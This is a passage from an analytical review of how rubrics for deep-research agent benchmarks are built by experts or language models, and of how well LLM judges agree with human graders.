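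| Minutes per criterion | 67 | 65 | 1.1 to 1.5, for the first draft only |

The near match with ResearchRubrics is partly luck, since the two teams organised the work differently and both figures include time spent on the tasks themselves. Even so, it suggests that starting from other people's requests doesn't reduce the work of writing criteria, because the expert still has to find and check the answers.

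LifeSearch may get more from its hour of work, because its experts had to verify facts, while those at ResearchRubrics could often write from general knowledge. DRACO's first drafts seem to have taken much less time. Its total time per criterion is unknown, but it would include two rounds of review for every task and starting over on many of them. Even so, a model's help with the draft probably explains much of how DRACO could include twice as many criteria per task as LifeSearch.

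### What a request loses when it becomes gradable

DRACO's filter classifies "Which TV should I buy?" as a question that needs repair. The suggested repair is to compare three particular 77-inch models by brightness, colour accuracy and motion handling. Experts can agree on the answer because reviewers have measured all three. But someone who asks which television to buy usually doesn't know which models to consider or whether brightness matters in their living room. A good adviser would help with these choices. In the repaired version, the benchmark builder has already made them, and the agent only has to look up the measurements.

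The same thing happens whenever a builder adds a country, a date range or a list of companies. Each addition removes a decision that the agent would have faced in real use, so the benchmark can't test whether the agent makes that decision well. An agent that follows precise instructions very well but is poor at guessing what people mean could therefore score very well on both benchmarks and still disappoint the people whose requests the tasks were based on.

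Asking the user is one sensible response to a vague request, but neither benchmark has a user who can answer. DRACO tests a single exchange. LifeSearch instructs agents never to ask for human help and to carry out the task as written even if "the premise seems off". Agents from OpenAI and ByteDance sometimes asked questions anyway, which could end the run without a report. Wang, Jin and colleagues count this as a failure, which is correct under their rules, but with a real user the same question might have led to a better report.

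A builder could avoid some of this loss by keeping the request vague and recording the user's circumstances separately. A model playing the user would reveal them only when the agent asked, and experts could write precise criteria because the circumstances would be fixed. DRACO suggests future work on testing whether agents ask useful questions. Logs are a poor source for such a test because the privacy step removes many of the circumstances and nobody can ask the user for them. Hired writers would be a better source because a builder can ask them what they meant.

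## Construction records: criteria generated by language models

A language model can write a rubric for any question within minutes, so some builders use model-written criteria instead of experts' criteria. This makes it easy to write long rubrics and cover many topics. But nobody who knows the subject has decided what a good report must contain, so the builder needs another reason to trust the criteria.

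### DeepResearch Bench and the charge of circularity

For *DeepResearch Bench*, people with a doctorate or more than five years of experience proposed the 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, but the judge model writes the criteria. The builders fixed four headings in advance: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. For each task, the model weights these headings, then writes criteria under each one and weights those too.

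The judge doesn't return yes-or-no verdicts. It reads the agent's report next to a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion. The weighted scores give each report a total, and the final score is

score = report's total ÷ (report's total + reference's total)

A report's score is its total divided by the sum of its total and the reference's, so a report as good as the reference scores 50%. If the report's total is 6 and the reference's is 8, the score is 6/14, or 43%. The builders added the reference because the judge tended to give every report high marks when it read them one at a time. The formula makes agents look closer in quality than they are, since a report with half the reference's total still scores 33%.

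Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the criteria and scored the reports. Google's research agent, which runs on the same model, generated the reference reports and also ranked first in the comparison, with 48.88 to 46.98 for OpenAI's agent. Sharma and colleagues warn about this kind of circularity. If Gemini is biased toward a certain kind of report, the same bias may affect the criteria, the agent's reports and the scores.

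The reference reports are probably the smallest part of the problem. Any report that the judge prefers to the reference scores above 50%, and OpenAI's agent narrowly beat Google's on instruction following. An agent compared with its own earlier work should also score close to 50%. The criteria and the judge matter more, because they could favor Gemini's tendencies whatever the reference was.

The builders reply that their scores agree with people's. More than 70 annotators with a master's degree and relevant expertise scored reports from four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks, with three annotators per task. The annotators received only basic guidance, so the model's criteria didn't influence them. In *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, Wang and colleagues quote 71% agreement and a correlation of 0.60. The agreement figure is the share of pairs in which the method and the experts preferred the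 same report, and guessing would give about 50%.

That is decent evidence that the scores measure something experts care about, but it doesn't settle whether the judge favors Google's reports. The agreement rate doesn't show which agents benefit in the 29% of pairs where the judge and the experts disagree. It would be more useful to know how often the judge preferred Google's report when the experts preferred a rival's.

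Later users have changed parts of the method. Liu used a version with GPT-5.5 as the judge and the same generated criteria, weights and reference reports. Gemini no longer does the judging in this version, but any bias from Gemini in the criteria would remain. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* adds structured checklists to the tasks to make scoring more precise and easier to reproduce.

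The model also writes the criteria without researching the question, and a different judge wouldn't fix that either. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* that criteria written from a model's memory mostly test surface qualities such as clarity and coherence. Their agent searches the web for relevant facts and common mistakes before it writes any criteria. One of their example criteria rules out a specific false claim about the speed of a standard component of language models. They use these criteria to train models, but the argument applies equally to benchmarks.

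### LiveResearchBench and the reviewed checklist

In LiveResearchBench, a model writes the checklists and people review them. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a paper on AI systems for personal devices, describes the benchmark as 100 expert-curated tasks from daily life, business and academia, built with more than 1,500 hours of human labor. That is about 15 hours per task, compared with 28 for ResearchRubrics and 22 for LifeSearch. The saving is smaller than one might expect from model-written criteria, although some of the hours must have gone into the tasks.

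The tasks require up-to-date information, so the right answers may change from month to month, and self-contained criteria would soon be wrong. According to *ScholarGym* (2026), the LiveResearchBench paper acknowledges that checking reports is costly and noisy without a fixed correct answer. Reviewers can remove bad checklist items, and can add missing ones if the model's draft hasn't anchored them, but they can't provide a fixed answer when the correct one keeps changing.

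### DRBench Pro and its Wikipedia links

Huang and colleagues solve this problem by giving the model a fixed source. For DRBench Pro, they chose two starting articles from Wikipedia in each of 24 domains. Claude Opus 4.8 selected 50 links from each starting article, then up to five from each article it reached, stopping three links from the start. This produced a tree of about 1,500 links for each starting article. The model then made three tasks from each tree, each based on ten of the 50 main branches.

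Each link becomes one criterion, so these settings limit a task to 10 + 50 + 250 = 310 criteria. The average is 306, so a rubric would be about the same size for a small subject as for a large one.

One task asks for a history of the roguelike, a type of video game named after *Rogue* (1980). The model wrote the request without naming the linked articles. The task's self-contained criteria require a report to state, among other things, that *Rogue* spread partly because a popular version of the Unix operating system included it, and that Ken Arnold wrote the first "curses" library, which let programs place characters anywhere on the screen.

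Criteria generated by language models are also cheap. Huang and colleagues report $1,611 in model costs for the 144 tasks, or about $11 per task and less than 4 cents per criterion.

Counting the criteria a report meets would give most of the weight to the outermost links, which make up 80% of the total, so Huang and colleagues calculate two scores from the tree.

Breadth measures how many of the ten main branches a report covers, and every branch counts equally. Within a branch, the first link is worth 60% and everything beyond it 40%, and the same split applies at the next link. Depth measures how far a report follows chains of related facts. It gives the most weight to the branches the report covers best, and gives less credit for facts beyond a missing link. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth, so a report needs both to score well.

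Two reports on the British television producer Lew Grade illustrate the difference. Perplexity's agent scored 27 for breadth and 55 for depth, while Grok 4.5 scored 54 for breadth and 30 for depth. Their overall scores were almost the same, at 39 and 40.

Most of the criteria also carry little weight. The next table gives their shares of the breadth score in a complete tree.

| Distance from the starting article | Criteria per task | Share of criteria | Share of the breadth score |
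|---|---|---|---|
| one link | 10 | 3% | 60% |
| two links | 50 | 16% | 24% |
| three links | 246 | 80% | 16% |

Ten criteria therefore account for more than half of the breadth score, and a criterion at the outer edge has about a hundredth of the weight of one next to the starting article.

### Would an expert ask for it?

Huang and colleagues had people mark 12 reports against their rubrics, which produced 3,695 verdicts. Two annotators judged each criterion independently, and a third settled disagreements. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro F1 of 0.893 against these verdicts. Macro F1 averages the judge's scores on "covered" and "not covered", penalizing both missed and mistaken verdicts, and a perfect score is 1. The result is good, but it only shows how well the judge can tell whether a report contains a fact. The annotators didn't have to decide whether the fact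 belonged in the report.

Wikipedia's editors link to an article because a reader might want to look something up, which is a much lower standard than an expert would apply to a report. Claude selected the links for relevance, but some of the published roguelike criteria are still doubtful. For example, one requires a report on the genre's origins to explain that games can generate very large worlds from predefined "seed" values. Huang and colleagues call this an "optional technical extension", yet a report that leaves it out fails the criterion.

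Criteria based on links also can't cover everything an expert would look for. One question in the roguelike request is why the genre's defining features survived when computers changed so much. None of the 12 published criteria covers this question, perhaps because the answer is an argument rather than a relation between two articles. An agent could answer the most interesting part of the request badly without losing points on these criteria.

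Another test gives some indirect evidence on which criteria matter. For 12 tasks, three experts rated six reports each from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. Huang and colleagues compared the experts' rankings with those from several scoring methods, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| What the experts rated | Scoring method | Kendall's tau |
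|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | share of all criteria met | 0.508 |
| Overall quality | square root of breadth times depth | 0.751 |
| Breadth | share of the ten nearest criteria met | 0.643 |
| Breadth | full breadth score | 0.696 |

The simple share of criteria does worst, which suggests that many of the links aren't very important to experts. The ten nearest criteria alone come close to the full breadth score. The other 296 help mainly by separating reports that would otherwise tie. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to treat 306 criteria as four times as informative as the 71 in DeepResearch Bench II.

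The benchmark also seems to reward closeness to Wikipedia. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5 when it could search the web and 47.9 when it could search only a copy of Wikipedia. The two setups also differed in how they organised the research, so limiting the search to Wikipedia may not explain the whole gain.

The topics are further from everyday use than the list of domains suggests. The two starting points for travel are a medieval pilgrim route and an ancient Greek guide to sailing the Indian Ocean. For health, they are the nineteenth-century doctors Ignaz Semmelweis and John Snow. Few people with a health question want to know about Semmelweis, although Huang and colleagues rated all 144 requests as having good research value, and some would make excellent essay questions.

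Unlike *DeepResearch Bench*, DRBench Pro directly tests for circularity. Claude Opus 4.8 built the benchmark and Claude Opus 5 came first on it, so Huang and colleagues had a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten of the tasks. Claude stayed in first place, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 10.2 to 6.0. All four agents tested also scored at least 12 points lower than before. Ten tasks are too few to establish the size of the effect, but a model family may well have an advantage on a benchmark it built, and the level of the scores clearly depends on the builder.

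### Simple questions that grow into research tasks

The benchmark in *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, from August 2026, has no fixed source. Wang and colleagues start with simple factual questions and have GPT-5.5 make them harder, round by round. In each round the model does three things:

- It answers the current question by searching the web.
- It arranges the relevant findings as a network of research steps, each with checkpoints that state what a report should contain.
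- It looks for findings it hasn't used yet and writes a harder question that includes them.

The process stops when the network has stayed the same for two rounds, which takes an average of 14 rounds and 265 searches or page visits. Of 1,000 starting questions, 963 reached that point, and Wang and colleagues kept the 500 with the most steps. The whole run cost about $10,000, or 19 cents for each checkpoint in the finished benchmark.

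This approach addresses Mei and colleagues' objection because the model researches the subject before writing the criteria. It also ensures that each question has an answer on the web. But the rubric contains only what one model happened to find and selected as relevant, so an important point that the model's searches missed can't become a checkpoint.

One starting question is "which legislation was responsible for changing the voting age in the united states brainly". Brainly is a homework site, so somebody probably typed this into a search engine. After ten rounds, the question has become a request to reconstruct the legal history of the Twenty-Sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971. The agent also has to determine when the amendment took effect and explain why an ordinary federal law wasn't enough.

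The rubric has 16 steps. Grouped by subject, their weights are:

| What the steps cover | Weight |
|---|---|
| The amendment's path through Congress, the states and certification | 64% |
| A complete chronology, with the legal effect | 22% |
| Why an ordinary law wasn't enough | 8% |
| Which amendment it was, and its text | 2% |
| What it changed about voting rights | 2% |
| When it took effect | 2% |

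A constitutional lawyer would be unlikely to choose these weights. How an official sent certified copies to the state governors is worth 9%, slightly more than the whole explanation of why the country needed an amendment. The chronology step offsets this a little by repeating some of the other points. The imbalance arises because the formula measures how a step connects to later steps rather than how important it is to the reader.

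Each task also has a short version without hints, which Wang and colleagues score with the same rubric. In the short version of the voting age task, the agent has to explain how the change happened, when it took effect and why a normal law wasn't enough. An agent could do all of this well in a page and still fail the checkpoints on committee reports and certified copies. Agents scored an average of about 16 points lower on the short versions. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that agents rely on explicit guidance, but some of the drop may come from criteria that agents had no reason to meet when given only the short question.

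### What the 182-hour review found

Three senior researchers spent 182 hours reviewing 100 of the 500 tasks. They rated each task as good, medium or poor on 11 questions, such as whether the rubric covers the important points and whether its weights are reasonable. Of the 1,100 majority ratings, 1,094 were "good" and six were "medium". The reviewers also checked all 10,695 checkpoints in these tasks and found them reliable.

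These results are almost too good. In ProfBench, reviewers flagged 41% of the criteria that specialists had written. It is possible that GPT-5.5 writes much better criteria than people with a doctorate, but there are more likely explanations. ProfBench's reviewers were looking at drafts, while these researchers saw finished tasks and had only three grades to choose from. They also worked quickly:

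182 hours × 60 ÷ 10,695 checkpoints ≈ 1 minute per checkpoint

This minute also includes time for the questions, the networks and the weights. If all three reviewers read every checkpoint, each had about 20 seconds per checkpoint.

Wang and colleagues describe the reviewers as familiar with information retrieval and deep research, not as specialists in the benchmark's 31 topics. Such reviewers can confirm that a checkpoint is clear and matches a source, but it takes a lawyer or a historian to decide whether a rubric on the Twenty-Sixth Amendment omits something essential. The reviewers rated the weights reasonable in 99 of the 100 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the voting-age example unless that task is unusual.

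### Comparing model-written and human-written criteria

A more direct way to judge a model's criteria is to compare them with criteria that people wrote for the same question. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) did this with ResearchRubrics. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote a rubric for each question. Another model then matched each generated criterion to the most similar human one, and each human criterion to the most similar generated one, and rated how close each pair was in meaning. The combined score runs from 0 to 1.

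| What the model had to work with | Similarity in meaning | Overlap in single words |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.514 | 0.224 |
| Rubrics for five random questions | 0.501 | 0.335 |
| Rubrics for similar questions | 0.576 | 0.339 |

When the model was given random examples, its wording became much closer to the human writers', but its criteria were no closer to theirs in meaning. Examples from similar questions improved both. So a model can easily learn how people word criteria, but has more trouble finding the points they considered important.

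These scores measure how closely the model's criteria match the human writers' criteria, but not which were right when they differed. Dhole calls a generated criterion a "hallucination" if it doesn't sufficiently resemble any human one, but it might be a good point that the human writers, who didn't have to be specialists, forgot. It is also hard to know whether 0.576 is low, because two people who independently wrote rubrics for the same question would not reach 1 either. Their similarity would be the fairest standard for the model.

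A better test is whether two rubrics give the same answers similar scores, since a benchmark exists to produce scores. Dhole ran this test on HealthBench, where doctors had written both the criteria and a set of answers. Scores from the rubrics the model wrote unaided had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores from the doctors' rubrics. Giving the model examples from similar questions raised this to 0.55. A version of the model trained directly on the doctors' rubrics came close to their wording but reached only 0.46.

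The doctors' answers scored 0.37 on average under the doctors' own rubrics and slightly below zero under the rubrics the model wrote unaided. A published example suggests that this happened because the model assigned negative points to good behavior. In the example, a woman in labor at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. The model's rubric has five criteria with positive points, such as recommending transfer to a hospital, which add up to 17. It also has five criteria with negative points, but these describe things a good answer should do, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". The deductions also add up to 17, so a perfect answer would meet all ten criteria and score zero.

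The similarity score can't detect this mistake because it compares only the text of the criteria, not their points. A stronger model, like those that built DRBench Pro and the evolved tasks, would probably not make it so consistently. The mistake is easy to miss when reading criteria that sound sensible, but it becomes obvious once someone uses the rubric to grade a good answer.

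## Agreement studies: can a model judge apply expert criteria correctly?

A rubric gives a fair score only if the judge applies it correctly. To test a model judge, researchers have people and the model mark the same reports against the criteria, then count how often their verdicts match. In one study the best model does as well as people, but in another it is probably wrong about twice as often as a specialist. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers set up the comparison.

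### Four measures of agreement

Suppose that people and a model judge each mark 100 criteria, with these invented results:

| | People: met | People: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Judge: not met | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match, which is (12 + 76) ÷ 100 = 88%. A judge that marked every criterion "not met" without reading the report would still get 80%.

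*Balanced accuracy* is the average of a judge's accuracy on the criteria that people marked as met and its accuracy on the rest. The judge agreed with people on 12 of the 20 met criteria (60%) and 76 of the 80 others (95%), so its balanced accuracy is 77.5%, compared with 50% for the lazy judge.

*F1* for a verdict is twice the number of criteria on which the judge and the human graders both gave that verdict, divided by the number of times the judge gave it plus the number of times the graders did. For "met" this is 24 ÷ (16 + 20) = 0.67, and for "not met" it is 152 ÷ (84 + 80) = 0.93. *Macro F1* is the average of the two, which is 0.80 here, compared with 0.44 for a judge that always answers "not met".

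*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance. If the judge and the people handed out their verdicts at random, but as often as in the table, they would both say "met" 3.2% of the time and both say "not met" 67.2% of the time, and so agree on 70.4% of criteria. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

kappa = (88 − 70.4) ÷ (100 − 70.4) = 0.59

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on software for grading with rubrics, tested a model on marking students' answers to chemistry questions. On one criterion, the model matched the human graders on 93% of 29 answers, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0. Nearly every student had met the criterion, so a judge could get 93% agreement and a kappa of 0 by passing every answer.

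### What the benchmark builders found

For ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues had nine annotators mark 303 reports, one from each of three agents on each of the 101 tasks. Three models marked the same reports. With yes-or-no verdicts, the models' macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the judge and which agent's reports it marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge of reports from two of the three agents. Sharma and colleagues report that the model judges were 12 to 17 points or more below the best agreement between people.

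When they allowed half credit, macro F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad. Some of the fall comes from having three verdicts instead of two, because a judge that guesses gets a macro F1 of 0.33 with three equally common verdicts and 0.5 with two. The yes-or-no figures also count "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which hides every disagreement between those two verdicts. Still, the figures suggest that graders find it hard to agree on what partly meets a criterion.

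The highest agreement with the annotators, 0.76, is for Gemini marking the reports of Google's own agent. This is weak evidence against self-preference, because Gemini would probably have disagreed with the annotators more often if it had passed those reports too easily. But GPT-5 also agreed with the annotators most on Google's reports, so those reports may have been easier to mark.

For DeepResearch Bench II, Li and colleagues had people grade ten reports covering a mix of tasks, agents and file formats, which gave about 700 verdicts at 71 criteria per task. Against these verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an accuracy of 91.75% and an F1 of 89.6%. GPT-5 was 3 points lower on accuracy but 11 points lower on F1. Li and colleagues chose their judge using the same ten reports, so the winner's score is probably slightly too high.

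An accuracy of 91.75% means about six wrong verdicts in a rubric of 71 criteria. If all six raise the report's score, or all six lower it, the score is off by 8 points, but if three raise it and three lower it, the errors cancel out. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how far off the score is.

In the LifeSearch study by Wang, Jin and colleagues, two or three specialists independently marked each of 20 reports, half of them in Chinese, against 402 criteria in total. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.715. They disagreed on 65 criteria (16%) and settled these by discussion. The team then compared the final verdicts with those of four models in 11 set-ups, which varied in reasoning effort and randomness. Accuracy ranged from 75.6% to 84.25%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest.

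The disagreements between specialists give a rough estimate of a single specialist's accuracy. When two specialists disagree, one must be wrong, so 65 disagreements mean about 32 mistakes per specialist on average, or 92% accuracy. If three people marked every report, the figure would be between 89% and 95%. These estimates assume that discussion never overturned a unanimous verdict, but they suggest that the best judge made about twice as many mistakes as a specialist.

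Running the judge several times hardly improves its accuracy. Wang, Jin and colleagues ran every set-up three times, and a majority vote never raised accuracy by more than 0.42 points. The least accurate of the 11 set-ups, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99% of the criteria, so it was repeating its mistakes.

### RuVerBench: a judge as accurate as people

The most favourable result comes from RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests judges rather than agents (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*). Each of its 1,615 deep research items pairs a report with a human-checked criterion from ResearcherBench, ResearchRubrics or DeepResearch Bench II. Another 843 items come from programming.

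A team of hired annotators and a separate internal group each marked every item. They agreed on 90.4% of the verdicts, including those on programming, with a kappa of 0.808. The researchers then rechecked every disagreement against the report. On the deep research pairs, the two groups averaged 94.5% balanced accuracy against the final verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94.7%, Kimi K2.6 92.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 91.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, got 51.6%, little better than guessing.

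The comparison favours the people, because any verdict the two groups agreed on was counted as correct. It is impressive for a model to match them despite this advantage.

The conditions favored agreement, however. Peng and colleagues tried out four teams of annotators and hired the most accurate. They also gave the annotators detailed rules, for example that a paraphrase counts as meeting a criterion and a partial match does not. They left out about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a requirement to use "the most up-to-date information" without specifying a date.

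### Why these figures cannot be ranked

| Benchmark | Verdicts marked by people | Who settled the correct verdict | Best judge | Its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | about 7,800 | nine annotators | Gemini 2.5 Pro | macro F1 of 0.72–0.76 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | about 700 | annotators | Gemini 2.5 Pro | accuracy of 91.75% |
| LifeSearch | 402 | two or three specialists, after discussion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | accuracy of 84.25% |
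| RuVerBench | 1,615 | two groups, with disagreements rechecked | Gemini 3.1 Pro | balanced accuracy of 94.7% |

Self-contained criteria may not explain the gap between the top two rows, where the judge is the same and the benchmark with self-contained criteria appears to be ahead by at least 16 points. One row gives macro F1 and the other gives accuracy, and in the invented example the same verdicts scored 0.80 on one measure and 88% on the other. The reports, the annotators and the share of criteria met also differed.

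LifeSearch and RuVerBench make a better comparison. Both also used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and about 39% of RuVerBench's deep research criteria were met, an even enough split that accuracy and balanced accuracy are close. The judge did 10 points worse on LifeSearch. If the wording of the criteria mattered most, it should have done better there, because LifeSearch aimed to make every criterion checkable without browsing, while RuVerBench includes many criteria from ResearchRubrics and ResearcherBench, which Li and colleagues consider too coarse.

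The 6% of criteria that Peng and colleagues removed can't explain the gap. Had those criteria stayed in, and had the judge been right on only half of them, its result would have been about 92%:

0.94 × 94.7 + 0.06 × 50 ≈ 92

A more likely explanation is that people agreed less on LifeSearch in the first place. Its specialists had a kappa of 0.715, and a judge can't reliably match verdicts that specialists dispute. The specialists may also have used their own knowledge of the subject, whereas RuVerBench's annotators were told to use only the material in front of them. Peng and colleagues also gave the judge one criterion at a time, while the judge in LifeSearch seems to receive a report's whole rubric at once. Self-contained wording may still be useful, but it clearly doesn't guarantee high agreement.

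RuVerBench could provide a more direct test, since it contains both kinds of criteria and the same people marked them all. However, it doesn't report accuracy by source benchmark. The closest figure, in the appendix, is a rank correlation of 0.82 between 18 judges' rankings on reports the source benchmarks had published and their rankings on reports generated for the study. The new reports all belong to ResearchRubrics, while the published ones mix DeepResearch Bench II with ResearcherBench, so this only roughly compares coarse criteria with self-contained ones. A correlation between rankings also can't show whether one group of criteria is harder, because the ranking would stay the same if every judge lost 10 points on ResearchRubrics. Peng and colleagues have released the data, so anyone could quickly calculate accuracy by source, but any differences might partly reflect the reports, which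 came from different agents for each benchmark.

They do break down results by what each criterion checks. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on format and 93% on numbers and dates, but 86% on reasoning. Most of the other judges were also weaker on reasoning and facts than on format. Even a criterion that states its expected content in full can be hard to mark if that content is an argument, because the judge has to decide whether a different argument is equivalent.

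### How good judges go wrong

Peng and colleagues found that model judges commonly make two kinds of mistake. Sometimes a judge passes a report that meets only part of a requirement. For example, one criterion required all the information in a report to fall between 2019 and 2023, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a report that gave this period as its scope but used older evidence further down. Other times a judge adds a requirement that isn't in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described how GitHub filters out copies of public code, because the report didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard.

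The best judges rarely make these mistakes on the same criteria. The wrong verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16% on average. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that mistakes depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the criterion. That seems right, but judges with error rates this low would overlap by only about 4% if their mistakes were unrelated, so some criteria are probably hard for all of them.

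The small overlap also suggests that extra computing would be better used on a panel of different models than on asking one model repeatedly. A panel could correct mistakes that only one of its models makes, though Peng and colleagues didn't test this. If a judge has an 80% chance of getting a particular verdict right, taking the majority of three independent tries raises that to 90%. But if it has only a 30% chance because it misreads the criterion, voting lowers that to 22%. In RuVerBench's deep research tests, extra votes from the same model never added more than 1.2 points.

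### Agreement does not show that a judge can spot falsehoods

The annotators for RuVerBench decided whether a report contained what the criterion required. They did not check whether that content was true, and they were told not to open links. If a criterion is coarse, an annotator without medical training might pass the invented report that blames teething for muscle weakness in infants, and so might the model. The two would then agree on a report that is wrong. High agreement therefore shows that the judge applies a criterion as a careful reader would, but not that it catches errors.

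Some evidence on judges' knowledge comes from Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. They gave models two to four reports on the same question and asked which was best, without showing them the rubric. The correct answers came from the original benchmarks' scores, which annotators with a doctorate or studying for one then checked. The team analysed 52 wrong judgments by three models on 20 hard questions:

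| Why the judge chose the wrong report | Share |
|---|---|
| It valued qualities that the rubric didn't cover | 63.5% |
| It lacked knowledge and took a true statement for a false one | 7.7% |
| It overlooked missing or invented references | 7.7% |
| It mistook length and layout for depth | 7.7% |
| Other, where the model gave no reasoning | 13.5% |

In one case, two reports on China's highest-grossing films gave a figure of 154.46 *yi* yuan. One *yi* is 100 million, so this is about 15.4 billion yuan, or 2.1 billion dollars, which is the correct total for *Nezha 2*, a film released in January 2025. Qwen3 misread *yi* as "billion", converted the figure to 21.5 billion dollars and called it "clearly fabricated". It counted this against only one report, though both gave the same number. A self-contained criterion that included the correct total would have prevented the mistake, because the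 judge would not have needed prior knowledge of the film.

Missing knowledge therefore accounts for a small share of the mistakes. When a model classified all the wrong judgments, not just the 52, the share was 12.1%. This is weak evidence about coarse criteria, because the category covers true statements that a judge rejected, while Li and colleagues worry about false statements that a judge accepts. The study would seldom detect such errors, because its correct answers come from scores that mostly reward covering the right points. The closest example is in the row on references, where Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a report with no references because of specific details such as a "60.82% power reduction", while acknowledging that the citations might not be real.

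When model judges used their own standards, their most common error was rewarding qualities that the rubric writers hadn't considered important, such as recent sources. This supports giving judges a rubric. The judges did even worse when they scored each report separately instead of comparing two directly, with accuracy on pairs 25 points lower on average. This was partly because they repeatedly gave scores of 80 or 85 to reports of different quality.

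### When the ranking depends on the judge

Mistakes in single verdicts would matter little if they affected every agent equally. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether they do by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same reports from three agents against all 931 ResearcherBench criteria. The last column has the original results from Xu and colleagues, who used an older Claude model.

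| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 69.2 | 81.0 | 69.3 |
| OpenAI | 62.0 | 77.1 | 70.3 |
| Grok 3 | 57.9 | 61.8 | 44.1 |

The two newer judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They ranked the agents in the same order, but their scores for OpenAI's agent differ by 15 points, more than the gap between OpenAI and Google under either judge. Comparing Google's score from one judge with OpenAI's from the other could therefore give the wrong order. Google's lead is statistically significant under Claude (p = 0.003) but not under Gemini (p = 0.22), and OpenAI was slightly ahead in the original results.

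In 452 of the 600 disagreements (75%), Gemini marked a criterion as met and Claude did not, so the disagreements don't cancel out. Without human verdicts, nobody can tell whether Gemini is too lenient or Claude too strict. The gap between the judges also varies by agent, from 4 points for Grok to 15 for OpenAI, so the choice of judge changes the measured differences between agents.

The judges agreed much less about the agents on single questions. They ranked all three in the same order on 15 of the 65 questions (23%), while guessing would produce the same order about 17% of the time, since three agents can be ordered in six ways. The overall ranking is fairly stable only because it averages over many questions, which is a good reason for a benchmark to have many tasks as well as many criteria per task.

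Agreement was also lowest on the strongest agent's reports, where it matters most for a benchmark. Kappa was 0.40 for reports from Google's agent, and only 0.31 on their core criteria, compared with 0.65 for those from Grok 3, clearly the weakest agent. Weak reports often leave a point out altogether, which any judge can see, but strong reports are more likely to cover it in some form, so the judge has to decide whether that is enough. As agents improve, more verdicts will probably require this harder decision. Both judge models are behind the current best, and newer ones may agree more closely.

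### Experts agree on criteria more than on reports

People also disagree about deep research reports, and they disagree much more when they judge a whole report. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of reports. Three experts, from a group of 16 with at least a master's degree, chose the better report in each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation.

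For single criteria, the kappas were 0.715 in LifeSearch, 0.808 in RuVerBench and 0.912 in ProfBench. Agreement was much lower on pairs of reports, partly because Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports on each question, so many pairs were close in quality. Many single criteria are easy to mark because the report never mentions the subject.

The rest of the contrast has two possible explanations. Criteria may remove disagreement, because experts who look for one thing at a time overlook less, or they may move it to an earlier stage, when somebody chooses and weights the criteria. No study discussed here distinguishes between these explanations, so what follows is inference.

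There is some evidence that careful work reduces disagreement. The annotators who checked the rankings for Liu and colleagues agreed on 63% at first and on about 85% after discussion. Liu and colleagues dropped the items the annotators still disagreed on, reasoning that each report might have its own strengths. Presumably the annotators had at first missed things in long reports and changed their minds when a colleague pointed them out. A list of criteria should help in a similar way.

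But the choice of criteria can determine which report wins, as in one question they used from ResearcherBench. It concerns two ways of improving small language models, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and distillation (learning from a larger model's outputs). Three of the rubric's nine criteria, worth 6 of its 18 points, require the report to explain why distillation works better. Report A explains this and earns 10 points. Report B earns 6, including 2 for experimental evidence that reinforcement learning also works on small models. All three models that judged without the rubric preferred B, which Liu and colleagues count as a mistake.

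Without the three criteria on distillation, 12 points remain. A then has 4 of them (33%) and B has 6 (50%), so the ranking reverses although no verdict has changed. Two specialists could agree on all nine verdicts and still disagree about which report is better, because only one of them thinks the case for distillation deserves a third of the points. A high kappa on the verdicts would not reflect that disagreement.

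Lv and colleagues scored pairs of reports with general criteria that people had written for research reports of any kind. The report that experts preferred got the higher score 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. With criteria written for each question by a model they had trained on experts' choices, it did so 65.7% of the time. Here too, whether a rubric reflects experts' opinions seems to depend heavily on which criteria it contains, however reliably a judge can apply them.

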